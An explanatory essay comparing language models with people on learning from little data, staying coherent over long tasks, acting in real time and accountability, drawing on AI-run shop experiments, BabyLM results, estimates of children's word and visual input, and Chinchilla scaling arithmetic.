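# Where language models fall short of people: learning from little data, staying coherent, acting in real time and answering for decisions

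## What is being compared when a language model is set beside a person?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing and then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. It can then answer questions, write software and, with some extra programming, work on a computer for hours. Language models match or beat people on many written tests, but they are worse at learning from little data, keeping a long piece of work coherent and responding as things change around them. Nobody can hold a model to account for a decision, either. These differences matter far more when the model works alone than when a person reads every answer before using it.

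### From predicting text to taking actions

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, which researchers call a weight, and whatever the network has learned sits in the weights. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, sets most of them. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being the unit of text that it reads and writes (about three quarters of an English word). The training program checks which token really came next and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have been likelier. Over the whole body of text, it tries to make this sum small:

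$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. A confident wrong guess adds far more to the sum than a confident right one, which adds almost nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run this stage for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

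A pretrained model continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably do what someone asks, so developers add a second stage, post-training. Part of this is further training on worked examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes this as manufacturing data, because the developer uses computing power to find good attempts and then trains the model to predict them, much as it once predicted internet text. One common method has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice. The method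 works only if the model already has some chance of producing a correct attempt, so companies pay human experts to write examples in many fields.

Once a model goes into use, its weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases an updated version, often after more fine-tuning. A customer's correction on Monday therefore doesn't change the weights the customer uses on Tuesday. One reason, according to *SoftModel* (2026), a proposal for networks that keep learning in service, is that free changes to the weights cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old, and the usual remedies protect old knowledge by giving up some capacity to learn. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds a commercial reason, which is that a released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs no longer cover the model if the operator changes its weights. Both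 papers propose ways around the restriction, which is a reason to stress its drawbacks, but the restriction itself is standard practice.

Whatever a model picks up in use must therefore come from its input. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, and in-context learning is picking up a task from examples or instructions inside that window. The notation in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) shows exactly how this differs from training. Let $\pi_{\theta_0}$ be the original model, $f$ a fact and $x$ a question. Putting the fact in the input gives $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid f \oplus x)$, which has the same weights and a longer input. Training on the fact gives $\pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot \mid x)$, which has new weights and only the question as input. The effect of the longer input ends when the fact leaves the window.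 Continual learning, which happens during use and lasts afterwards, would need a lasting change, either in the weights or in a store the model reliably consults.

Programmers enable a language model to take actions by running it in a loop. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, gives the model a goal and a list of tools, with a set format for requesting each one. If the model writes a request, such as to set the price of a candle to $14, the software carries it out, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the software reaches a limit. The whole system is called an agent. The model inside it can act only through the software, and it is inactive and receives no input between runs.

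### Two managers, one shop

Suppose the owners of two identical online shops, selling candles and greeting cards, go away for a year, one leaving a person in charge and the other an AI agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something close to this in *Project Vend*. In spring 2025, it and the evaluation firm Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs later opened a street-front shop in the same city. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, as Observer reported in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). People stocked the shelves in both places, but the agents chose the goods, set the prices and answered messages, which is most of the work of running an online shop.

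**Sample efficiency** is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The agent starts the year ahead, since it has read more about suppliers and sales tax than almost any newcomer to retail. The gap is in how much experience it needs to learn about this particular shop, including its customers, courier and damaged deliveries. To measure the gap, one fixes a level of skill, such as a month without a loss-making sale, and counts the examples, corrections or hours of practice each manager needs to reach it. In the office store, an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Most people would need to be told only once.

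**Sustained coherence** is keeping to one goal, with consistent beliefs and decisions, over a long piece of work. For example, a coherent manager who sets a returns policy in March still applies it in September. Researchers can measure this by the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, or by repeating one task many times and checking whether the model fails in the same way each time. The office agent had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window, but notes help only if the agent looks at them. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs had to tell the agent to search its own memory for the rule before it recommended dismissal. Forgetting may not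 be the whole explanation, because leniency alone might have caused just as long a delay. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, and *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* (Entrepreneur) describes an agent that approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop with no staff.

**Closed-loop action** is acting while using the results of each action to correct the next. The manager must notice the result and respond before the situation changes again. Suppose a popular video sends 300 buyers to a candle when only 40 are left. The person sees the orders pile up and takes the listing down. The agent can do the same only if the scaffolding runs the model in time and the model answers quickly, and many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. A good test lets the situation keep changing while the model computes, and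 compares the result with a version in which the situation pauses until the model answers.

The office store provides evidence about whether an agent notices relevant information, but not about how fast it reacts, since a vending fridge rarely needs an answer within a second. A customer told the agent that it was selling Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free, but the agent didn't change the price. It raised a price in response to demand only once. These were failings of a particular model with particular tools. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), with newer models and better software, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting, but the agents still needed a great deal of human help.

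**Accountability** means having to explain a decision, bear its consequences and put it right. Suppose each manager promises a refund that the shop's terms don't allow. The owner can ask the person why, and can dock a bonus or end the contract. The agent can produce an explanation too, but it has no money or job to lose, so the consequences fall on whoever runs it. When a customer complained of wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The 2024 ruling, which Sookman (2024) quotes, rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. California Civil Code section 1714.46 similarly bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according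 to the law firm Baker Botts.

Better test scores cannot close this last gap. A model that made half as many mistakes would still not be liable to the customer, and a legislature could change who pays without any change to the model. An inspector can check whether, for each kind of decision, some person or firm has the duty to explain it, the means to pay for it and the power to reverse it. At Luna's shop, Andon Labs legally employs every worker, and people at the lab reviewed the dismissal and carried it out.

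### Three choices that decide the result

Anyone who compares a model with a person has to choose which person, which model, and what to hold equal. These choices can change the result more than a year of progress in AI does.

How far a language model falls short of people depends on which people are tested. One test in Lappin's review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) involves classifying how two sentences from computer science articles relate to each other. On a scale where 100 is perfect, experts in the field scored an estimated 89.3 and non-experts 79.8. The best model, an older one called RoBERTa, scored 77.2, about 12 points below the experts but fewer than three below the non-experts. This dependence on who is tested is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to state how many people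 took part and what made them experts. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human scores on a set of abstract puzzles, cautions that its averages describe a typical online worker at the pay rate offered, and that another rate or a tighter time limit might have produced different averages.

RoBERTa had been trained on examples of the sentence task. Llama-2, a general language model given only three examples in its input, scored 51.8 on the same test. The two models differ in more than their training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to practice. The human lead therefore ranges from under 3 points to almost 38, depending on which people and which model are compared. Instructions can also affect the comparison. Researchers had reported that language models failed on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, where people did better, but the people had received instructions and the models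 had not. When a later experiment included two worked examples in the input, even the smaller of its two models did at least as well as people. In the shop, the comparison likewise depends on whether the agent is given a handover note and whether its developer has already trained it on a thousand simulated shops.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, sets out conditions for comparing two learners fairly. Both must be able to learn the same range of tasks, and they must start with comparable prior knowledge. The tester must then fix a threshold of skill and compare how efficiently each learner reaches it, rather than the highest skill each attains. By this standard, a model that outperforms every shopkeeper after learning from a million shop records has not been shown to be the better learner. The condition about prior knowledge is very hard to meet,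 because a person has been learning from experience since childhood, while a model has been trained on a large part of the internet.

An employer would compare a person and a model given equal time and money, rather than equal data. Dwarkesh argues for this comparison, though he stresses how wasteful the training is, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, which nobody can do with a human education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, takes a similar approach. Its 24 human experts had the same computing budget, the same clock time and the same AI model to write their code, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, which sets a demanding human standard. A comparison at equal data shows how well each learns, but an employer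 deciding whom to hire needs one at equal budgets, because the person may learn from less data while the model costs less.

However the comparison is set up, the person in it will make mistakes. People forget policies, drift from plans and arrive late, in one case to 17 of 23 shifts. Experts also err within their own fields. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), human experts identified the real findings 63.4% of the time, while language models of that period averaged 81.4%. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. People also rely on calendars, checklists and colleagues, so a fair comparison of the two shops would let both managers keep notes.

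The comparison is pressing in 2026 because hard tests no longer separate models from people. By the end of 2025, leading models had scored above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations, and some had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies are also giving agents work that lasts for months without anyone approving each step. Andon Labs, for example, plans to leave Luna in charge for the full three years of the lease.

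## How much more data does a language model need than a person?

Children hear roughly six million to sixty million words before they start school. Developers train a language model on trillions. Estimates of the gap range from a thousandfold to more than a millionfold, mostly because people differ in whom and what they count. If the count also includes everything a child sees, the child may have received more data than the model.

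### Counting words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimates rough upper and lower limits on how many words a person hears and reads. A child among talkative people hears at most about a million words a month, which comes to 60 million by age five and a little over 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds at least 10 million words a year, so 15 years of steady reading brings a 20-year-old's total to about 400 million. In a household with little talk, a child hears about 100,000 words a month, or six million by age five. Frank rounds the total at age 20, without books, to about 30 million. He extrapolated these figures from samples, since nobody has recorded every word a person heard in 20 years.

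On the model side, the best figures come from open models, whose weights anyone can download and whose developers often disclose the size of the training set. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. At three quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words and 40 trillion is 30 trillion words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had only about half a trillion tokens. Dividing each model's words by each person's gives these ratios:

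| Person | Words so far | GPT-3 (0.38 trillion words) | Llama 3.1 (11 trillion) | Llama 4 Scout (30 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 900 | 28,000 | 75,000 |
| 20-year-old, little talk and no books | 30 million | 13,000 | 380,000 | 1 million |
| Five-year-old, talkative home | 60 million | 6,000 | 190,000 | 500,000 |
| Five-year-old, quiet home | 6 million | 60,000 | 1.9 million | 5 million |

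A model from 2020 was trained on about a thousand times as many words as a well-read adult has taken in, and newer models on tens of thousands of times as many. The ratio reaches a million or more only when a new model is compared with a person who has heard very little. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of data, says that models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more data than children, who acquire language from 100 million words or fewer. That fits training sets of 0.1 to 1 trillion words, which are small by current standards. The ratio has grown because developers kept adding text while children went on hearing about as much as before.

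According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper rate of 12 million words a year, a person would take in about 1.1 trillion words in that time, and would need 2.5 million years to take in the 30 trillion words used to train Llama 4 Scout.

Developers of the leading closed models mostly keep the size of their training sets secret. Dwarkesh puts frontier training sets at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, against roughly 200 million for a person reaching adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. At 100 trillion tokens, the ratio would be 500,000. His human figure is half of Frank's for a well-read 20-year-old, so the ratio is uncertain even when the model's total is known.

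These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because they compare learners with different skills. A 20-year-old who has taken in 400 million words speaks one or two languages and knows a few subjects well. A model trained on 30 trillion words can discuss contract law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and much of its training text presumably went into that breadth. The size of the training set is therefore a poor guide to how much text the model needed for any one skill, such as forming a grammatical question.

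### Counting what a child sees

Words are also a tiny part of what reaches a child's brain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated the visual part in slides from a 2024 talk at Harvard. He took two million optic nerve fibres, gave each a rate of 10 bytes per second, and multiplied by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in the first four years:

$$2\times10^{6} \times 10\ \text{bytes/s} \times 5.76\times10^{7}\ \text{s} \approx 1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

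A four-year-old has received an estimated total of over a thousand terabytes of data. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. On these figures, the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model, and by age 12 the ratio reaches about 170.

The rate per fibre looks too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured how much information the output cells of guinea-pig retinas carry while the animals' eyes view natural scenes. They estimated that a human retina, with about a million such cells, sends roughly 10 million bits per second. That is 10 bits per fibre per second, an eighth of LeCun's 80. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so counting both in full overstates the input. A rough allowance is to multiply one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2. With about 200 million waking seconds by age 12, the total becomes

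$$10^{6} \times 10\ \text{bits/s} \times 1.2 \times 2\times10^{8}\ \text{s} = 2.4\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 300 terabytes.

The text estimate needs updating too. Forty trillion tokens at two bytes each is 80 terabytes, so the 12-year-old has taken in about four times as much data. But a token is about four characters long, and English carries only about one bit of information per character, so a good compressor could shrink the training set to about 20 terabytes. The child is then ahead by a factor of 15. Hearing, touch and balance might double that. By either count, what a 12-year-old has seen is within about one order of magnitude of a large text training set. At age four, with the same corrections, the two are nearly equal in raw storage.

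The calculation relies on data from guinea pigs and a guess about how much the second eye adds. It also compares compressed text with vision that only the retina has compressed. A child sees the same kitchen thousands of times, and compressing that repetition would shrink the child's total by an unknown, perhaps large, amount. Leading models also train on images and video, which the text figure leaves out. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they do about as well as sighted people at whatever doesn't depend on sight, so human-level learning can't require a large stream of visual data.

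The estimate does rule out the claim that models get far more data than children. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 300,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old who has heard 100 million, but the child has received 15 times as much data as the model if vision is counted by its information content. The narrower claim that models need far more language than people still holds. To find out how much more, researchers have trained models on as many words as a child hears and compared the results.

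### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks competitors to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), an entry in the first round, these sizes reflect an estimate that children encounter two to seven million words a year. At seven million a year, a child would take about 14 years to reach 100 million.

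Much of the evidence on grammar comes from a test called BLiMP. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the two sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "the keys to the car are missing" and "the keys to the car is missing". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty paid people, each judging 335 pairs, scored roughly 0.9 individually and 0.96 with their answers pooled.

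*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the winning models from three rounds. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, did best on BLiMP, scoring 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing around 50 million words, so they do better than the model trained on 100 million words with half as much data.

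The winning methods changed the model's training task. Chatbots use causal models, which predict each token from the earlier text alone. A masked model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, was a masked model in which each layer could draw on all the earlier layers. GPT-BERT trained one network on both kinds of prediction. The 2025 winners built on GPT-BERT and hid easy tokens less often, so the model trained more on hard ones.

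These ideas have produced little progress on BLiMP since the first round. With 10 million words, ELC-BERT scored 0.80 in 2023 and GPT-BERT 0.81 in 2024, and neither 2025 winner beat GPT-BERT. The 2025 rules were tighter, though, and the competition also ranks entries on other tests. The best purely causal model in the comparison, which is more relevant to chatbots, was a version of GPT-2 that scored only 0.75 after training on 100 million words.

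GPT-BERT gained five points on this test from ten times as much text. If that trend continued, it would match people, at a score of 0.9, with roughly 600 million words, about 12 times what a five-year-old has heard. This estimate rests on only two data points, so it is only a hint that the gap for basic grammar is much closer to tenfold than to ten-thousandfold. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* is consistent with that. In the first round's evaluation, the winners outscored even Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens, or about 15,000 times as many words as the larger BabyLM track allows. Most of those extra words evidently did little for the skills in that evaluation.

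The trend does not hold for harder grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, not "is", which comes first. A child who had learned only to move the first such verb would say "is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children rarely hear sentences that show the difference. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on questions of this kind, and that increasing the training text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. On a wider set of rare constructions, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 0.65.

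Another test checks which kind of rule a model learns when its training examples fit two. The examples might fit both a rule about word order (does "the" come before "a"?) and one about grammar (is the main verb in the "-ing" form?). The test then uses sentences that fit only one of the rules. Most BabyLM entries followed surface rules, such as the one about word order. The winner of the 100-million-word track in 2023 leaned slightly towards the grammatical ones.

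Some of these comparisons may be unfair to people, who can judge a sentence as wrong without seeing a corrected version, which is harder than choosing between two. Others may be unfair to models, because the probability that a model gives a sentence depends mainly on its meaning, and pairing similar sentences removes only part of that influence. Other researchers have also found more grammatical knowledge in masked BabyLM models than the question tests suggest, including knowledge of constructions that look identical on the surface. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the experiments have not shown that a learner can acquire grammar from a child's input without inborn knowledge of language, though the experiments have not shown that this is impossible either.

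### How child-sized is the data?

The word limit restricts how much text a model gets, but not how many times it can train on that text. In the first two rounds, the organisers allowed any number of passes through the data, on the grounds that people can return to their memories and learn from them again. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that repeated passes are like returning to a memory. Since 2025 the limit has been 10 passes, but a model in the larger track can still process a billion words, more than twice the lifetime total Frank gives for a well-read 20-year-old.

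The rules don't limit computing power either, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the computation an entry used and its score. Some of the models' ability to learn from fewer words therefore comes from using more computation on each word. That helps a developer who is short of text, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model learns as a child does.

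The training text isn't much like what a child hears. Entrants may choose their own text within the limit, and GPT-BERT's was equal parts the official BabyLM collection, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing generated by a much larger language model. Only about 10% was speech directed at children. Through Cosmopedia, a model can also benefit indirectly from some of what the larger model learned from trillions of words, while staying under the 100-million-word limit.

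Training models on language closer to what children hear has had mixed results. The usual source of child-directed speech is CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, though it also includes a good deal of speech by the children themselves. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from CHILDES scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another comparison, GPT-2 did better when trained on a collection that was three quarters transcribed speech than when trained on Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which presents child-appropriate training text in many languages, cites a study of English, French and German in which child-directed speech did not consistently help models learn grammar.

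The evidence is mixed, but the failure to find a clear benefit is informative, because if models learned as children do, we would expect a child's input to help them. Bazin and colleagues suggest that transcripts may leave out something children rely on, such as who is speaking, or that children generalise differently from the same words.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the 2026 round in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. It keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) covers a separate competition for Chinese alone. Results in more languages will show whether the pattern is general, but some collections are less realistic than others. The Dutch one, for instance, contains very little transcribed speech.

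### Learning from a camera on a child's head

A transcript has no pictures, so some researchers record what a child sees and hears. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024) describes the best-known early case. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used recordings from a camera that an Australian boy, Sam, wore on his head between the ages of six months and just over two years. They trained a neural network on about 60 hours of this footage, roughly 1% of his waking life, to match the words adults spoke with the images that appeared at the same time.

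The researchers tested the network by giving it a word such as "crib" and four pictures to choose from. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had trouble with "hand" because most of the relevant footage came from the beach, where hands and sand appeared together. The result shows that simple association is enough to learn some words for visible things from very little data, but, as the psycholinguist Evan Kidd told Science News, it doesn't prove that children learn this way. Recognising a crib is also much simpler than using the word in a sentence, and verbs are harder to learn from this kind of footage because the camera recorded only a shaking picture when Sam ran.

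Adding vision to language training has proved difficult. The second BabyLM round had a track for models that learn from images and text together, and no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Researchers from Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure developed a newer project, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, which uses about 1,000 hours of footage from cameras on the heads of babies and toddlers, more than 16 times as much as Vong's team had. According to *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* ("Even the most advanced AI is not yet as clever as a baby"), on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, leading types of vision-language model did worse than expected on this messy footage, and worse than they did on curated data. Frank, who works on the project, and his team have since tried a different kind of model that is better at learning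 how objects move and how cause and effect work.

A child's eyes may deliver as much data as a frontier training set, but current methods extract little from footage like a child's. Nobody has yet tested a model on anything near the full amount, since even 1,000 hours is only about a sixteenth of the waking hours LeCun estimates for a child's first four years. A model trained on this footage also can't choose where to look or what to pick up, as the child did.

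### What about reasoning?

The skills researchers can test well at this scale are grammar and first words. People's hopes and worries about a model that can run a shop rest on other skills. Frank's example of human efficiency is a child learning the rules of a new board game at school, which even children who have heard comparatively little language can do. In 2023 he wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations, with no in-context learning.

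BabyLM has produced little evidence on this since. Some of its tests go beyond grammar to basic knowledge of the world and keeping track of objects through a story, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats several of these as supplementary because their results appear noisier. A model's BLiMP score doesn't show whether it could learn the board game. Frank also mentions that small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, write with surprising competence. But a large language model wrote those stories, so they have the same problem as GPT-BERT's textbooks.

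Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies human and machine learning at MIT, thinks that the order of learning matters as well as the amount. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he says that AI systems start out knowing nothing and can end up very capable, while children are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on them. If he is right, training a model on as many words as a child hears doesn't make the comparison equal, because the child begins to understand objects and people before learning the words for them. A fairer test would give a model that early understanding first, then 50 million words, and then the board game, and compare it with five-year-olds learning the same game from the same explanation. This would be difficult because most experiments with young children rely on toys, pictures and gestures as well as language.

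## Why do people learn from fewer examples, and could models catch up?

A five-year-old can pick up a new board game from one explanation partly because she already knows what a turn is and that players try to win. Such prior knowledge, whether inherited or learned, is a popular explanation for why people need fewer examples than models. Other explanations are that people have richer senses, that they choose what to practise and have teachers, that the brain is much larger than any model, and that people rehearse in their heads. Each probably accounts for some of the gap. Only the effect of size has a formula, and by that formula a larger model would reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten at most, while the gap is a factor of thousands or more.

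### What people know before they start

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people by changing a game so that they could rely on less of it. In the original browser game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then changed how things looked, or in one case how the ladders worked, but kept the layout and shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version.

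| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects become plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background textures hide where players can stand or climb | 4.7 |
| Objects look like something else, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 |
| Background textures as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
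| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues disappear together | about 20 |

In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and their movements were almost random. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average presumably leaves out the people who quit, so the true slowdown was probably larger.

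The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The agent, which was rewarded for finding new situations, needed about 4 million either way. Removing the familiar pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Players could still use some prior knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The larger game was too hard for the agent, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would have remained in the hardest version.

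People learn most of the knowledge that Dubey and colleagues hid, such as the fact that keys open doors, during childhood. Evolution would have to contribute something else. The most ambitious version of this explanation is that billions of years of evolution served as pretraining, so a baby starts life with something like a trained model. Dwarkesh objects that the genome is too small to hold one. It has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is 0.75 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The whole genome amounts to 0.00006 bits for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells.

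But a genome can help without specifying connection strengths. A foal stands within hours of birth, and its genome is about as large as ours. Evolution could have found a good layout for the network and a good set of rewards, such as relief from hunger, the attention of other people and the satisfaction of curiosity. Dwarkesh accepts something like this, and credits the researcher Adam Marblestone with the argument that the learning signals mattered more than the layout. Work on games gives this argument some support. Points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge that many learning agents never find any, yet Agent57, which received a reward for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including this one. Curiosity can't fully explain why people learn from fewer examples, though, because the agent that needed 4 million actions had a curiosity reward too.

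### Senses, choices and teachers

A child who hears the word "zebra" while looking at one has little left to learn, because years of looking and touching have already taught her what animals are. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around it. But people blind from birth learn without sight. Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who sign and read take in much less language than hearing people and are no less intelligent, though he cites no study for this.

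Even someone who can neither see nor hear still moves about, handles objects and feels the results, so these examples don't show that people can learn without contact with the world. The senses' contribution may depend much more on that contact than on the number of bytes they deliver.

People also choose much of what they learn from. In the ordinary version of the game with the key, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. A student likewise looks up the word she didn't understand and practises the step she got wrong, whereas pretraining gives a model the same text whatever mistakes it makes. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own attempts, but it still takes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. The agent in the smaller game took 4 million actions, all of which it chose itself. Choice seems to help mainly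 when the learner already has a good idea of which choices will be informative, so this explanation depends heavily on prior knowledge.

Teachers can also say what went wrong. A sentence of advice gives far more information than an automatic check that reports only success or failure, which gives at most one bit. But developers already pay for a lot of teaching. Dwarkesh says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. In the BabyLM competition, ordering the training material from easy to hard, as a teacher might, has also brought little improvement. A fixed order can't respond to what the pupil has just done, as a teacher can, so the question is still open, but there is little evidence that teaching explains much of the gap.

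### Would a model the size of a brain learn like a person?

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Dwarkesh guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. If each of the brain's synapses is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger than those models.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built with it:

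$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated.

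Training takes computation roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so a fixed budget fixes that product. Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less data. The size penalty falls by about $a$ percent of itself and the data penalty rises by about $b$ percent of itself. At the best split of the budget, the two changes cancel:

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{A}{N^{a}} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

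The two penalties therefore add up to $(1 + b/a)$ times the data penalty. Now let the number of weights grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, $D'$, that satisfies

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

With the original exponents, $a = 0.3392$ and $b = 0.2849$, even an infinitely large model would need only 8.5 times less data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, lower that maximum saving to 7.1 times. Dwarkesh, who uses this argument against the idea that scale will close the gap, rounds the maximum saving to about ten. With the corrected exponents, a model 20 times larger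 would need only four times less data.

It's unclear whether one synapse is equivalent to one weight. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single brain cell. The answer hardly affects this argument, because even infinitely many weights wouldn't reduce the data a model needs enough to match people.

The exponents would have to be very different to change the conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) treats the near equality of $a$ and $b$ as the key finding. If they are equal, the saving is $2^{1/b}$, so a thousandfold saving would need exponents of about 0.1. Published values are mostly above 0.24. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula is least accurate when size and data are most out of balance. They fixed this by raising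 the sum of the two penalties to a power. The derivation above also works for their formula, and the exponents they report for both formulas give savings of about 3 to 14 times.

The starting point matters more, because the derivation assumes a developer who splits the budget in the best way, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. Many developers instead train a smaller model on far more data, because it is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives 2,000 tokens per weight as an example of current practice. For a model trained that way on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula allows a saving of about 170-fold. Much of the apparent inefficiency of small models therefore comes from a deliberate choice to save money later, when the models are run.

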